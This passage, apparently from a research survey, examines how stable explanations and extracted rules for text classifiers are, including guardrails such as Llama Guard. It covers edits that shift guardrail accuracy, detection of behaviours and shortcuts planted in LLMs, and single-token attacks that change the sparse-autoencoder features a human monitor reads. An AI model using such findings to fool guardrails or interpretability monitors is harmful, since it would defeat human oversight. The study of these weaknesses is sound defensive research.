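| Guardrail and dataset | Edit | Change in guardrail's accuracy | Change in rules' accuracy | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, OpenAIMod | Unrelated text | −0.29 | +0.04 | 0.83 | at most 0.68 |
| Granite Guardian, OpenAIMod | Punctuation | +0.19 | −0.02 | 0.83 | at most 0.78 |
| Granite Guardian, HarmBench | Unrelated text | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.98 | at most 0.84 |
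| Llama Guard, HarmBench | Synonyms | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.97 | at most 0.84 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAIMod | Unrelated text | −0.02 | +0.13 | 0.57 | at most 0.79 |

The limits are approximate because the starting gap comes from a different sample than the 100 edited texts. For Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod, the gap in a random sample of 100 could easily differ from 0.01 by 0.08 either way, which puts the first limit between 0.60 and 0.76, still below 0.83. The method can also be inconclusive, as in the last row, where a limit of 0.79 is compatible with no change from 0.57.

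True fidelity can be far below the limit, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy gap. Before the edit, Granite Guardian and the rules disagreed on 17% of OpenAIMod texts, but their accuracies differed by only one point, so the other 16 points had cancelled out. If 16 points also cancelled out after the LLM added unrelated text, fidelity would be 0.52, about the same as a coin toss.

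A change in accuracy also doesn't show how many labels flipped. Suppose an edit to 100 texts makes a guardrail wrong on ten that it had labelled correctly, and right on ten that it had labelled incorrectly. Twenty labels have changed, but the accuracy is the same. Swapping words left the accuracy of both guardrails unchanged on OpenAIMod, which could mean that no labels flipped or that many did. A rise in accuracy is also evidence of instability. Punctuation raised Granite Guardian's accuracy on OpenAIMod by 0.19, so at least 19 of the 100 labels changed, but the paper counts this as robustness because it considers only falls in accuracy.

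The XSTest results are suspicious. All 28 changes in accuracy, for two guardrails and two rule sets under seven edits, are exactly zero. The guardrails and the rules also have exactly the same accuracy on the unedited texts, even though they disagree on 26% of texts in one case and 40% in the other. The program may have marked every answer wrong because the correct labels were in a different format, such as "unsafe" instead of "harmful". Until someone explains the zeros, these rows should not count as evidence of robustness.

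The researchers already had the guardrail's label and the rules' label for every edited text, so they could have run a better test without extra queries by counting how often the two matched. For texts on which the rules and the guardrail agreed before the edit, it would also help to report how often the edit changed only the guardrail's label, only the rules' label, or both.

Rules can also stop matching a classifier when nobody edits the texts. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) have LLMs write a rulebook for a classification task, with exceptions and examples for each rule. A large model applies the rulebook, and a small model is trained on the large model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improves the small model beyond what the rulebook covers. Zhou and colleagues present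 the rulebook as the global explanation of the final classifier. But the small model doesn't use the rulebook when it labels a text, and the last stage of training rewards it for doing better than the rulebook, so the rulebook's fidelity has to be measured on the finished model.

### How many changes a verdict survives

Rules can also describe what happens inside a classifier instead of the words in the text. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) translates the activations of fine-tuned LLM classifiers into words from the model's vocabulary. It keeps the three strongest words at each layer and position it inspects. The variable "worse" is on if that word is kept at any of these layers and positions, even if the text doesn't contain it. For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "worse" and "amazing" are both on.

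J-Miner ranks the variables by how much more often they are on for one label than for the other, keeps the top few and fits a scorecard to the classifier's labels. Across six two-label tasks, scorecards with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and those with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Scorecards built from 16 literal words reproduced 71.7%.

Much of the rules' 88.8% average fidelity arises because the classifiers are usually right, and rules that solve the task will match them on most texts. On 281 texts that the classifiers had labelled wrongly, the rules made the same mistake only 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's, average fidelity was still 88.7%.

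The scorecard makes it possible to calculate how many variables can change before its verdict does. Its score is

z = b + Σ wⱼcⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if variable j is on and 0 if it is off, wⱼ is the variable's weight and b is a constant. In this invented scorecard for the shop message, a score above zero means "complaint" and b is −1.0.

| Variable | Weight | State | Harmful change | Effect on the score |
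|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | +1.6 | on | turns off | −1.6 |
| refund | +1.2 | on | turns off | −1.2 |
| delay | +0.9 | on | turns off | −0.9 |
| insult | +0.7 | off | none | – |
| thanks | −1.4 | off | turns on | −1.4 |
| great | −1.0 | off | turns on | −1.0 |

The score is −1.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.7, and its distance from zero is called the margin. Gao and colleagues prove that the verdict stays the same whenever

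E⁻ < |z|,

where E⁻ is the total size of the changes that push the score towards zero. No single change in the table reaches 2.7, so the verdict survives any one of them. It also survives eight of the ten possible pairs. The exceptions are "anger" with "thanks", which add up to 3.0, and "anger" with "refund", which add up to 2.8. Even the three smallest harmful changes total 3.1, so any three of them reverse the verdict unless something offsets them. If "insult" turned on at the same time as those three, the score would be 2.7 − 3.1 + 0.7 = 0.3 and the verdict would survive four changes. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

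Gao and colleagues tested the scorecard on errors in reading its variables, not on edited text. They trained a small text model to predict the 16 variables without access to the classifier's activations, and put its predictions into the unchanged scorecard. On average, 3.7 variables per text were wrong, but the scorecard's verdict stayed the same for 88.2% of texts. The margin condition guaranteed this for 83.9%.

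The explanation can change a lot while the verdict stays the same. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the text model missed "amazing" and wrongly turned on seven negative variables. These errors changed half of the 16 variables and moved the score from −2.255 to −8.782, but the verdict was still "negative". A rule set can also match the classifier's labels more often while giving worse reasons for them. Additional training on the classifier's own probabilities raised the text model's fidelity from 91.1% to 93.3%, while its predictions of the variables became less accurate overall.

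The condition would hold for text edits too, because it doesn't depend on why a variable changed. A tester could read the variables before and after a typo and compare the total harmful change with the margin. But this would show only that the scorecard's verdict stayed the same. The classifier's label might still change, so the tester has to run the classifier as well as the scorecard.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues did edit texts, to check whether the variables were relevant to the classifier. They deleted the words where the most influential variable had appeared. This moved the classifier's output in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words did. In one comment that the classifier had labelled toxic, the variable "hate" appeared at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both words reversed the classifier's label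 and the scorecard's, while deleting two random words changed neither. This is good evidence that the variables matter to the classifier, but it doesn't show how typos or paraphrases affect the rules.

### Looking for rules that someone planted

High fidelity doesn't prove that a program has found the right rules. A stricter test is to plant a known rule in a model and see whether the program finds it.

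In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) added shortcut phrases to the training data of text classifiers to test whether their program could find them. The program looks for phrases that often occur with one predicted label, then replaces the text around each phrase with neutral passages. If the label stays the same, it keeps the rule that the phrase leads to that label. One rule it found was that "because he's" leads to a negative label, although the phrase expresses no opinion. On the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, the program found every planted shortcut.

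More complicated rules are harder to recover. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, added instructions to the prompts of five LLMs, all now superseded, to plant 14 behaviours in each. The study concerns generated text rather than labels, but the problem is similar. One instruction made a model write several paragraphs about any topic that was uncommon and at least moderately positive.

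Each model first rated thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or controversial they were. Sovrano then measured the length, readability and tone of the model's explanations of those topics, and used programs to search for rules that connect the ratings to these measurements. An existing program, RuleFit, builds many candidate rules from decision trees and keeps the most useful ones. Sovrano's version, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP values to favour rules about influential properties.

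The table shows how often the top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one.

| Planted behaviour | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two conditions combined | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Includes a condition with gaps, such as a rating of 1, 3 or 5 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| All 14 | 0.314 | 0.571 |

RuleSHAP still missed six of the 14 behaviours on average, even though the behaviours were simple and Sovrano had chosen properties that could express them. It also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor would have to search through them for the right ones.

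Most of the misses had the right effect but one wrong condition or threshold. When Sovrano measured whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted one, the two programs scored almost the same, with median correlations of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. Two rules can therefore look different and still do nearly the same thing, which matters when comparing rules from original and edited texts.

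Sovrano also checked whether rewording the rating prompt changed the ratings of 80 topics. The ratings agreed exactly in 87.5% of cases and within one point in 99.8%. A one-point shift can still move a topic across a threshold, and Sovrano did not report extracting the rules again from the new ratings.

### Changing the concepts with a single token

Rules can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an LLM's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name many of these features, for example "legal language". When Gao and colleagues used such features in place of their own variables, average fidelity rose from 89.9% to 91.7%. However, if the features change with every small edit, explanations based on these rules will change too.

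Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the single token that would change the active features most. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and texts of 5 to 30 tokens, including news headlines and film reviews. Replacing or adding one token cut the overlap with the original set of active features to roughly 20 to 30%. In another test, they used the search to push the features towards those of an unrelated text, which nearly doubled the overlap with it.

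The model's other internal information seemed to change much less. Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations to detect one broad property, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a review positive. The attack raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. A person monitoring the named features could therefore see a very different list while a probe's output stayed the same.

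This doesn't prove that the features should have stayed the same. The search could use any token, and one token is a tenth or more of a short headline. Li, Srinivas and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, which isn't always true of text. A probe that tests whether a headline is about business wouldn't detect that the headline now named a different company.

In a fairer test, GPT-4.1 mini replaced one word with an ordinary synonym, and on average 66 to 73% of the active features stayed the same. No synonym switched off any of the strongest features that Li, Srinivas and colleagues tracked, whereas searching for the worst token did so in about 90% of attempts. Synonyms therefore seem to affect mainly the weaker features. Rules that rely on a few strong features may be robust to accidental edits but still easy to attack, though the study did not test any rules.

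### Extracting the rules again

No published study appears to edit a set of texts, extract a text classifier's rules again and compare the two rule sets. As a rough prediction, random typos should affect a word-based rule set less than they affect the explanation of a single message. Suppose "refund" occurs in 200 of the shop's messages and typos damage 20 of them. The other 180 still link the word to complaints, and the 20 misspellings are probably too varied to enter the rules. Replacing "refund" with "reimburse" in every message would put a different word in the rules.

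*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) extracted rules five times from the same 90 paragraphs of written policy, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. Extraction from a classifier will probably vary more, because its rules aren't written down. Gajcin and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.83 for GloVE on OpenAIMod in one experiment and 0.74 in another with the same guardrail, and they don't explain the difference. Rules from separate runs may therefore differ noticeably even when the text hasn't been edited.

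*Text2NGAC* (2026) used one LLM to paraphrase sentences from access-control policies and a second to check that the meaning was preserved. The second LLM rejected 10 of 120 paraphrases. The study then extracted rules from the original and paraphrased sentences. Comparing the rules by exact match exaggerated their differences, partly because the extraction program copied verbs from the paraphrase into the rule. As a hypothetical example, a rule about who may "view" a file would count as different from one about who may "see" it.

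A test for a text classifier could combine these ideas as follows.

1. Collect about 1,000 texts for extraction and set aside another 500 for comparing the results.
2. Extract the rules five times from the unedited texts, with a different random seed each time.
3. Edit every text in the extraction set with one kind of edit. Check that the meaning has survived and record how many words changed. If a text fails the check, drop both versions.
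4. Run the classifier on the edited texts and extract the rules five more times, using the new labels. Repeat this with only the texts whose label stayed the same, and drop the others from the unedited set too.
5. Match rules that mean the same thing, such as "refund" and "reimburse", and report the results with and without this matching.
6. Compare every pair of rule sets, both by the rules they share and by the labels they give to the 500 other texts.

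For the shared rules, *MOSS* (2025), a study of stable rule sets, uses the Dice–Sørensen coefficient,

D = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A and B are two rule sets, and averages it over all pairs. If two lists of three rules each have two in common, D is 4/6, or 0.67. In the loan study, any two runs must have had a coefficient of at least 0.94.

A comparison of rule sets also needs to compare the labels they give, because ordered rules can swap places without changing any label. "If refund, then complaint; otherwise, if rude, then complaint" gives the same labels as the version that checks "rude" first. A decision tree can easily switch between the two orders when the two words are almost equally informative.

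Invented results for the shop's classifier might look like this.

| Rule sets compared | Average D | Same label on the 500 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited with unedited | 0.80 | 95% |
| Edited with edited | 0.79 | 95% |
| Unedited with edited | 0.62 | 94% |

Here the edits changed which rules the program found, since 0.62 is well below the 0.80 between separate runs without edits, but they hardly changed what the rules do. If the figure for edited texts compared with each other had also fallen to 0.62, the edits would mainly have made extraction noisier.

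The tester should also extract rules from a different sample of 1,000 unedited texts. If those rules differ from the original rules as much as the rules from the edited texts do, the edits change the rules no more than picking a different sample does.

The number of model runs needed depends heavily on the method. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies per text, GloVE would need about five million guardrail queries for each extraction from 1,000 texts. J-Miner runs the classifier only once on each text. It also chooses variables and fits the scorecard without random sampling, so the tester could skip the repeated runs and compare different samples of texts instead. For one of its usual sets of 2,400 texts, reading the variables before and after an edit would take 4,800 runs of a small model.

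## Finding out why an explanation changed

Suppose a customer's typo changes the top word in the shop's explanation from "refund" to "rude", while the label stays "complaint". At least four things could have caused this.

| Cause | What happened in the example |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | LIME might have put "rude" first on a second run of the unedited text. |
| A weakness of the explainer | The classifier uses both words as before, but the explainer scores them wrongly in one of the texts. |
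| A real change in the classifier | The classifier doesn't recognise the misspelt "refund", so it now relies on "rude". |
| A change of meaning | The edit altered what the message says, so the reasons for the label should differ. |

Only sampling noise and explainer weakness are faults of the explanation.

### A change that is correct

A simple classifier might label a message "complaint" if it contains "refund" or "late", and "question" otherwise. The shop message contains both words. The table shows the probability of "complaint" when a tester deletes them, first from the original and then from a copy with "late" misspelt as "alte".

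| Words deleted | Original | With "alte" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| refund | 1 | 0 |
| late (or alte) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the original, leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0, because removing either one doesn't change the label. After the typo, "refund" scores 1. The label stays the same, and both explanations are true even though they differ. The change is useful to know about because a second typo, in "refund", would now change the label.

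Readers can easily mistake the two zeros for a sign that neither word matters. Shapley values avoid this by giving each word 0.5, but they also change, to 1 for "refund" and 0 for "alte". A tester who expected the same explanation for both texts would wrongly reject both methods.

### The dispute over who is at fault

Researchers who attack explanations usually treat instability as a failure of the explainer. For example, Sinha and colleagues concluded from their attacks that LIME and integrated gradients were fragile. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model's reasoning may have changed instead. They point out that an unchanged label is weak evidence against this, because a two-label classifier that reasoned at random would still repeat its label half the time.

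Researchers trained a model to classify film-review sentences from selected words alone, about 20% of each sentence, so that its evidence could be seen without an explainer. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label but changed the selection. With up to 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of sentences had an edited version whose selected words shared none with the original selection, even though synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

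These are very large changes. Two random selections of four words from a 19-word sentence would have no word in common about 35% of the time.

The experiment shows that a model can reach the same label from different evidence, but not that this explains most of the instability in other studies. The model had to discard four fifths of each sentence, so the evidence it uses may change more abruptly than in a BERT classifier that uses the whole text. Ju and colleagues also searched for the worst case and relied on automatic filters to preserve the meaning.

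Two suggested remedies are to leave out low-confidence predictions and to test explainers on models trained to resist attacks. Neither would solve the problem. The "refund or late" classifier is completely confident, but its explanation still changes because the message contains more evidence than the classifier needs. Many confidently classified texts contain such surplus evidence. Training against attacks teaches a model to keep its label when a text is edited, but the model can do this by relying on different words, which changes the explanation.

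Zhang and colleagues also blame the model, but they regard the instability as a defect. When the label stayed the same, the top word still changed in 47% of cases for the encoders and 7.5 to 13.3% for the decoders. On 180 cases with BERT, LIME had a higher flip rate than leave-one-out (74% against 59%), and they concluded that the explainer was not responsible. But both explainers work by deleting words, so they may share a weakness on broken text. LIME's figure also includes an unknown amount of sampling noise. A gradient-based explainer would have been a better check.

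An unstable explanation is a problem for the person reading it, whatever the cause, as the attack studies rightly point out, but Ju and colleagues are also right that instability alone does not show that the explainer is wrong.

### Adding noise after the classifier

In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) made the most direct attempt to separate the classifier's effect on explanations from the explainer's. They added random noise either to the word embeddings, where it passes through the classifier and then the explainer, or to the output probabilities, where it affects only the explainer. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, using four datasets, and chose noise levels that reduced accuracy by similar amounts at both points.

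Adding more noise to the embeddings changed the explanations more. Noise in the output did not change the word rankings or the top five words at any noise level. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

However, the output test may have been impossible to fail. They calculate the noisy probability of label k as

P̃ₖ = (Pₖ + εₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ εⱼ),

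where εₖ is the noise for that label. If every copy of the text that LIME makes gets the same noise, as the formula suggests, the noise shifts all the probabilities by the same amount and multiplies them by the same factor. LIME's scores are then all multiplied by that factor, and their order can't change as long as it is positive.

Adding separate noise to each copy would almost certainly have changed the order. At the highest noise level, the standard deviation was 1, as large as the whole range of a probability. With 200 copies, each word's score would have had a random error of roughly 0.14, while the leave-one-out scores of "refund" and "rude" in the shop message differ by only 0.03.

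In a second, more informative analysis, Tang and colleagues simulated LIME's regression 500 times for a 20-word sentence and calculated its condition number, which measures how much a regression can amplify errors in its data. The number was always below 7, and a common rule of thumb treats anything under 30 as safe. For sentences of up to 40 words, it was mostly below 13. These results are reassuring for short texts, but the film reviews in their experiment averaged 268 words, which is more words than there were copies.

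Theory gives better support for their conclusion. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that for leave-one-out and Shapley values,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L × 2√d × ‖x − x′‖,

where φ gives the scores, x and x′ are the two inputs and d is the number of features. L is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. The formula applies when the explainer replaces removed features with fixed values or with values drawn from the data. A model with a smaller L therefore has a lower limit on how far its explanations can move. In tests on wine measurements and images of digits, networks trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce L, had more stable Shapley values.

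The limit applies to scores, so two nearly tied words can swap places even when the limit is low. The explainer also affects how much the scores can change. Lin and colleagues compare how strongly each method can react to changes in the model's outputs. An 11-word text has 2,048 versions with words removed. For the same total change in the outputs across all these versions, measured as a straight-line distance, the largest possible change in leave-one-out scores is about eight times that in Shapley values.

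Nobody appears to have repeated the noise experiment on newer text classifiers. A better version would use separate noise for each copy and keep that noise small enough to resemble the errors of a real system.

### Comparing several explainers

In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked five explainers on the same classifiers. The table shows the results for BERT when they replaced one word in each film-review sentence. For the second column, they chose the word by its importance. For the third, they chose it at random but still searched for the replacement that changed the explanation most.

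| Explainer | Rank correlation, important word | Rank correlation, random word | Top five words kept, important word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 3.45 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.76 | 3.14 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.55 | 0.65 | 2.92 |
| Plain gradients | 0.48 | 0.62 | 2.83 |

They report the same order for whole film reviews and for a recurrent network. They also conclude that word-deletion explainers are more stable than gradient-based ones, although integrated gradients ranked above leave-one-out.

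Every row uses the same classifier, but the differences between rows don't necessarily come from faults in the explainers. A real change in the classifier's behaviour can change different explainers' scores by different amounts. In the "refund or late" example, the typo raises the score of "refund" by 1 under leave-one-out and by 0.5 under Shapley values. Both results are correct, but a ranking by stability would favour Shapley values.

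Yang and colleagues also searched for edits separately for each explainer, so the explainers were tested on different texts. In a review that praised a film's "fine acting", the search for leave-one-out changed "fine" to "terrific", while the search for LIME changed "The movie exists" to "The special exists", which makes no sense. Four postgraduates rated how well the edits preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average ratings for BERT on these sentences were about 2.7 with one word replaced and 2.1 to 2.2 with three. Comparing explainers fairly requires running them all on the same pairs of texts.

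A test of stability alone would also reward an explainer that ignores the classifier. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) therefore tests whether the explanation changes when an edit flips the label, as it should. Manna and Sett replaced words, introduced typos or changed details such as names and numbers until BERT or DistilBERT gave a different label with at least 70% confidence. They measured the change in the explanation with the same distance as Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, but based it on a form of Kendall's tau that can compare lists with different words. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. For BERT on film-review sentences, LIME scored 0.74 to 0.86 and SHAP 0.70 to 0.84, while plain gradients scored 0.04 to 0.18. Manna and Sett present this as a necessary test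 of faithfulness, but an unfaithful explainer can still pass it.

The high scores may have a simpler cause, which is that the label being explained has changed. Each explanation is for whichever label the classifier gives. With two labels, a word that raises the probability of "positive" by 0.2 lowers that of "negative" by 0.2. When the label flips, every LIME score therefore changes sign and the ranking reverses, even if each word affects the classifier as before. Plain gradients often record only the size of an effect, so their ranking would not reverse.

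This would explain why changing a name or number, usually a small edit, produced the highest distance for LIME (0.86) and the lowest for plain gradients (0.04). It also fits the lower LIME scores of 0.54 to 0.68 on news items, which have four possible labels. Explaining the same label before and after the edit would remove the effect.

### A procedure for a single case

A tester who finds two texts with the same label but different explanations can look for the cause in four steps.

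1. Explain both texts many times with new random seeds, perhaps 50 times each as Conti and colleagues did. If the average scores for the two texts are no further apart than averages from separate batches of runs on one text, sampling noise is a sufficient explanation.
2. Run several explainers on the same pair, including one that doesn't delete words if the model allows it. If only one explanation changes, that explainer deserves a closer look. It may favour certain positions, as plain gradients favoured the start of the text in *Explanation Bias is a Product*.
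3. Delete the disputed words from both texts, one at a time and then together, and record the probability of the original label. Deleting them together matters because two words can each cover for the other, as "refund" and "late" do.
4. Ask people who have not seen the explanations whether the two texts mean the same. If a search program found the edit, this step should come first, since it may make the others unnecessary.

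Suppose that deleting "refund" from a message lowers the probability of "complaint" by 0.24, and deleting "rude" instead lowers it by 0.21. After a typo elsewhere in the message, the drops are 0.23 and 0.20, but the explainer now puts "rude" far ahead of "refund". The change probably comes from the explainer. If the drops after the typo had instead been 0.05 and 0.40, the classifier itself would be depending more on "rude".

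| Finding | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on one text differ as much as the two texts do | Sampling noise |
| Deletions have the same effects in both texts, but the scores differ | A weakness of the explainer |
| The effects of deletion change in the same direction as the scores | A real change in the classifier |
| Readers say that the texts differ in meaning | The edit, so the pair is no evidence of instability |

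An explanation can change for more than one reason at once. For instance, a typo might make the classifier rely slightly less on "refund", and sampling noise might then be enough to push the word out of first place.

The deletion step favors leave-one-out explanations, because leave-one-out also works by deleting a word. Ju and colleagues found this kind of bias when they judged three explainers with different tests. Leave-one-out won when the test deleted the highest-scoring words. An explainer that considers likely substitutes for each word won when the test replaced them with such substitutes, and one that works with blank padding won when the test used padding. *Noiser* (2025) also warns that even minor changes can make a text unlike anything in the training data. Repeating the step with neutral words in place of the deleted ones is therefore a useful check. If the two versions give different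 results, the cause of the change in the explanation remains uncertain.

The right measurement also depends on what people take the explanation to mean. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of test by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

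For example, suppose the shop's interface highlights only "refund" when it explains the simple classifier's label. If staff think this means the word was enough for the label, the tester should keep only "refund" and check that the label stays the same. It does for both the original text and the one with the typo in "late", so the highlight is correct in both. If staff think it means the label depended on the word, she should delete "refund" instead. The probability of "complaint" then stays at 1 in the original text but falls to 0 in the one with the typo, so the highlight is correct only in the edited text.

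A tester who can see inside the model can also check whether its internal processing changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the model's internal representation. A high ratio means that the explanation changed much more than the representation did, which suggests that the explainer is responsible. They tested the measure only on tables of data. In text, many words have scores near zero, so percentage changes become huge, and in the "refund or late" example they are undefined. Ordinary distances between the scores would work better. A large internal change is also weak evidence by itself, because much of it may be unrelated to the label.

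*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a more specific check for image classifiers, which tests whether an output still depends on the internal features that supported the original prediction. For text, a tester could switch off the features that supported "complaint" in the original message and see whether both the original and the edited message lose that label. If only the original loses it, the classifier probably used different features to reach the same label for the edited message.

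## Making explanations and rules more stable

The remedy depends on why explanations change. More sampling reduces noise in the explainer, and more realistic test texts can correct some of its other weaknesses. If a typo makes the classifier itself rely on a different word, only retraining or replacing it will help. A developer who can do neither can still hide unimportant changes from readers by showing less detail.

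### Averaging repeated runs

Suppose LIME scores "refund" 0.05 higher than "rude" on average, but the gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. Averaging n independent runs divides that standard deviation by √n. If the errors are normally distributed, "refund" will rank above "rude" about 69% of the time with one run, 84% with an average of four runs, and 98% with an average of 16.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average lead | "Refund" ranks first | Two such averages disagree on the top word |
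|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 69% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 84% | 27% |
| 11 | 0.030 | 95% | 9% |
| 16 | 0.025 | 98% | 4% |

The last column is the flip rate a tester would measure without editing the text. Eleven runs are enough to get the order right 95% of the time. Confirming the order takes more runs because the tester doesn't know the true lead. A 95% interval around the measured lead excludes zero only about half the time with 16 runs, and about 80% of the time with 32.

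At LIME's default of 5,000 copies per run, 16 runs take 80,000 queries. A single run with 80,000 copies would be about as precise, but separate runs also show how large the noise is. Near-ties take many more runs to resolve. With a lead of 0.01, it would take 400 runs to match the reliability of 16 runs here. Explainers that add random noise to the input can average in the same way. *Noiser*, for example, uses ten noise vectors to make its scores more consistent.

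Averaging scores over several runs removes only random error, so it doesn't protect against an adversarial edit that changes the true scores. It can even make the attack more reliable. If an attacker finds a synonym that puts the true score of "rude" 0.05 ahead of that of "refund", one run would rank "rude" first 69% of the time, and an average of 16 runs would do so 98% of the time. Averaging helps only when the attacker picked an edit that seemed to work because of random error in a run.

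Averaging explanations over paraphrases might make them more stable still. The developer would explain the classifier's output for ten rewordings of a message, match the corresponding words and average their importance scores. If an attacker had changed "play tennis" to "toy tennis", most paraphrases would probably restore the normal phrase. There appears to be no published test of this idea. The averaged explanation would also describe a group of similar messages rather than the original alone, so it could hide that the classifier treats the original differently.

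### More natural neighbouring texts

XPROB, the method that Cai and colleagues developed, avoids the broken sentences that LIME's random deletions produce by editing real texts. It starts with similar texts that have the opposite label and inserts words from the text it is explaining. To place a word w between positions i and j of a borrowed text, replacing anything in between, it looks for the positions that maximise

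P(w | words just before) × P(w | words just after) / e^(j − i).

It estimates both probabilities by counting word sequences in an archive of texts. The denominator makes it less likely to replace long passages. For the shop message, it might start with "My order was early and your support was great", replace "great" with "rude", and later replace "early" with "late". After collecting about 400 such texts, it fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does.

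Cai and colleagues tested stability with 200 adjective-noun pairs, using one recurrent network. They put each pair into five similar restaurant-review sentences and measured how much each word's score varied. Two of the explainers they compared, XPROAX and ABELE, create neighbouring texts with a neural text generator.

| Explainer | Average adjective score | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the score |
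|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.441 | 0.109 | 25% |
| XPROAX | 0.441 | 0.148 | 34% |
| ABELE | 0.139 | 0.062 | 45% |
| XPROB | 0.551 | 0.082 | 15% |

ABELE is the least stable of the four relative to the size of its scores. It has the smallest standard deviation, but mainly because its scores are small.

XPROB took about one second per text on BERT, compared with 0.16 seconds for LIME, but its explanations looked more faithful. On Amazon reviews, edits based on XPROB's explanations lowered BERT's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.35 for LIME's. This comparison favours XPROB, however, because it also suggests opposing words to insert, such as "ridiculous", while LIME can only identify words to remove.

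The stability test did not include typos, which are a particular problem for XPROB. Its published rules allow a word to be inserted only if it appears in the archive next to at least one of the neighbouring words. A rare misspelling such as "refnud" would therefore never enter the generated texts, and the linear model could not score it. Correcting the spelling first would avoid this, but the explanation would then describe the corrected message.

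### Training a more stable classifier

Adversarial training rewards only correct labels, so any benefit to explanations is a side effect. FAR training adds a direct penalty when the explanation changes. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, adapted it from images to medical text. For each training text s, a search looks for the edited version s̃ that maximises

(1 − γ) × loss(s̃) + γ × d(A(s̃), A(s)),

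where loss is the classification error, A gives the word scores and d is the distance between two explanations. Training then adjusts the classifier to minimise

(1 − δ) × loss(s̃) + δ × d(A(s̃), A(s)).

The constants γ and δ set how much weight the explanation gets. On abstracts of cancer research, both were 0.85.

Ivankay and colleagues tested the classifiers by replacing up to 5% of the words in a text and searching for the replacements that changed the explanation most. The table gives the cosine similarity between integrated gradients before and after these edits, and the F1 score on unedited texts.

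| Training | Cancer abstracts: similarity | Cancer abstracts: F1 | Drug reviews: similarity | Drug reviews: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| FAR | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

FAR made explanations much more stable on both datasets. It did not reduce accuracy on drug reviews, but it reduced it considerably on cancer abstracts. Precision on the abstracts fell from 0.78 to 0.62 while recall hardly changed, so the classifier assigned more wrong labels. FAR also made explanations more stable for explainers it had not trained on. On drug reviews, for example, the similarity for DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

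These results probably overstate the protection, because the same search program supplied the edits for both FAR training and the test. A different attack might do more damage, and Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives no guaranteed lower bound on stability. They trained on four A100 graphics cards, and FAR processed the cancer abstracts in batches of 4 instead of 128. They report no FAR results for hospital discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words. On those summaries, adversarial training left the similarity for integrated gradients at zero and lowered F1 from 0.64 to 0.60.

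A developer can also decide in advance which words should matter. An attribution prior is a set of target scores for the words in each training text, and training pulls the classifier's own scores towards it. The loss in *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) is

L = L_ce + β ‖aᵖ − aˢ‖²,

where L_ce is the usual classification loss, aᵖ the prior, aˢ the classifier's integrated-gradients scores and β the weight of the penalty. The priors combine integrated gradients from an ordinary RoBERTa with two sets of scores from Llama 3 8B. For one of these sets, the prompt lists all the possible labels, so that the LLM favours words that separate similar ones. In a request about an alarm, "alarm" fits both "set alarm" and "query alarm", while "check" distinguishes them.

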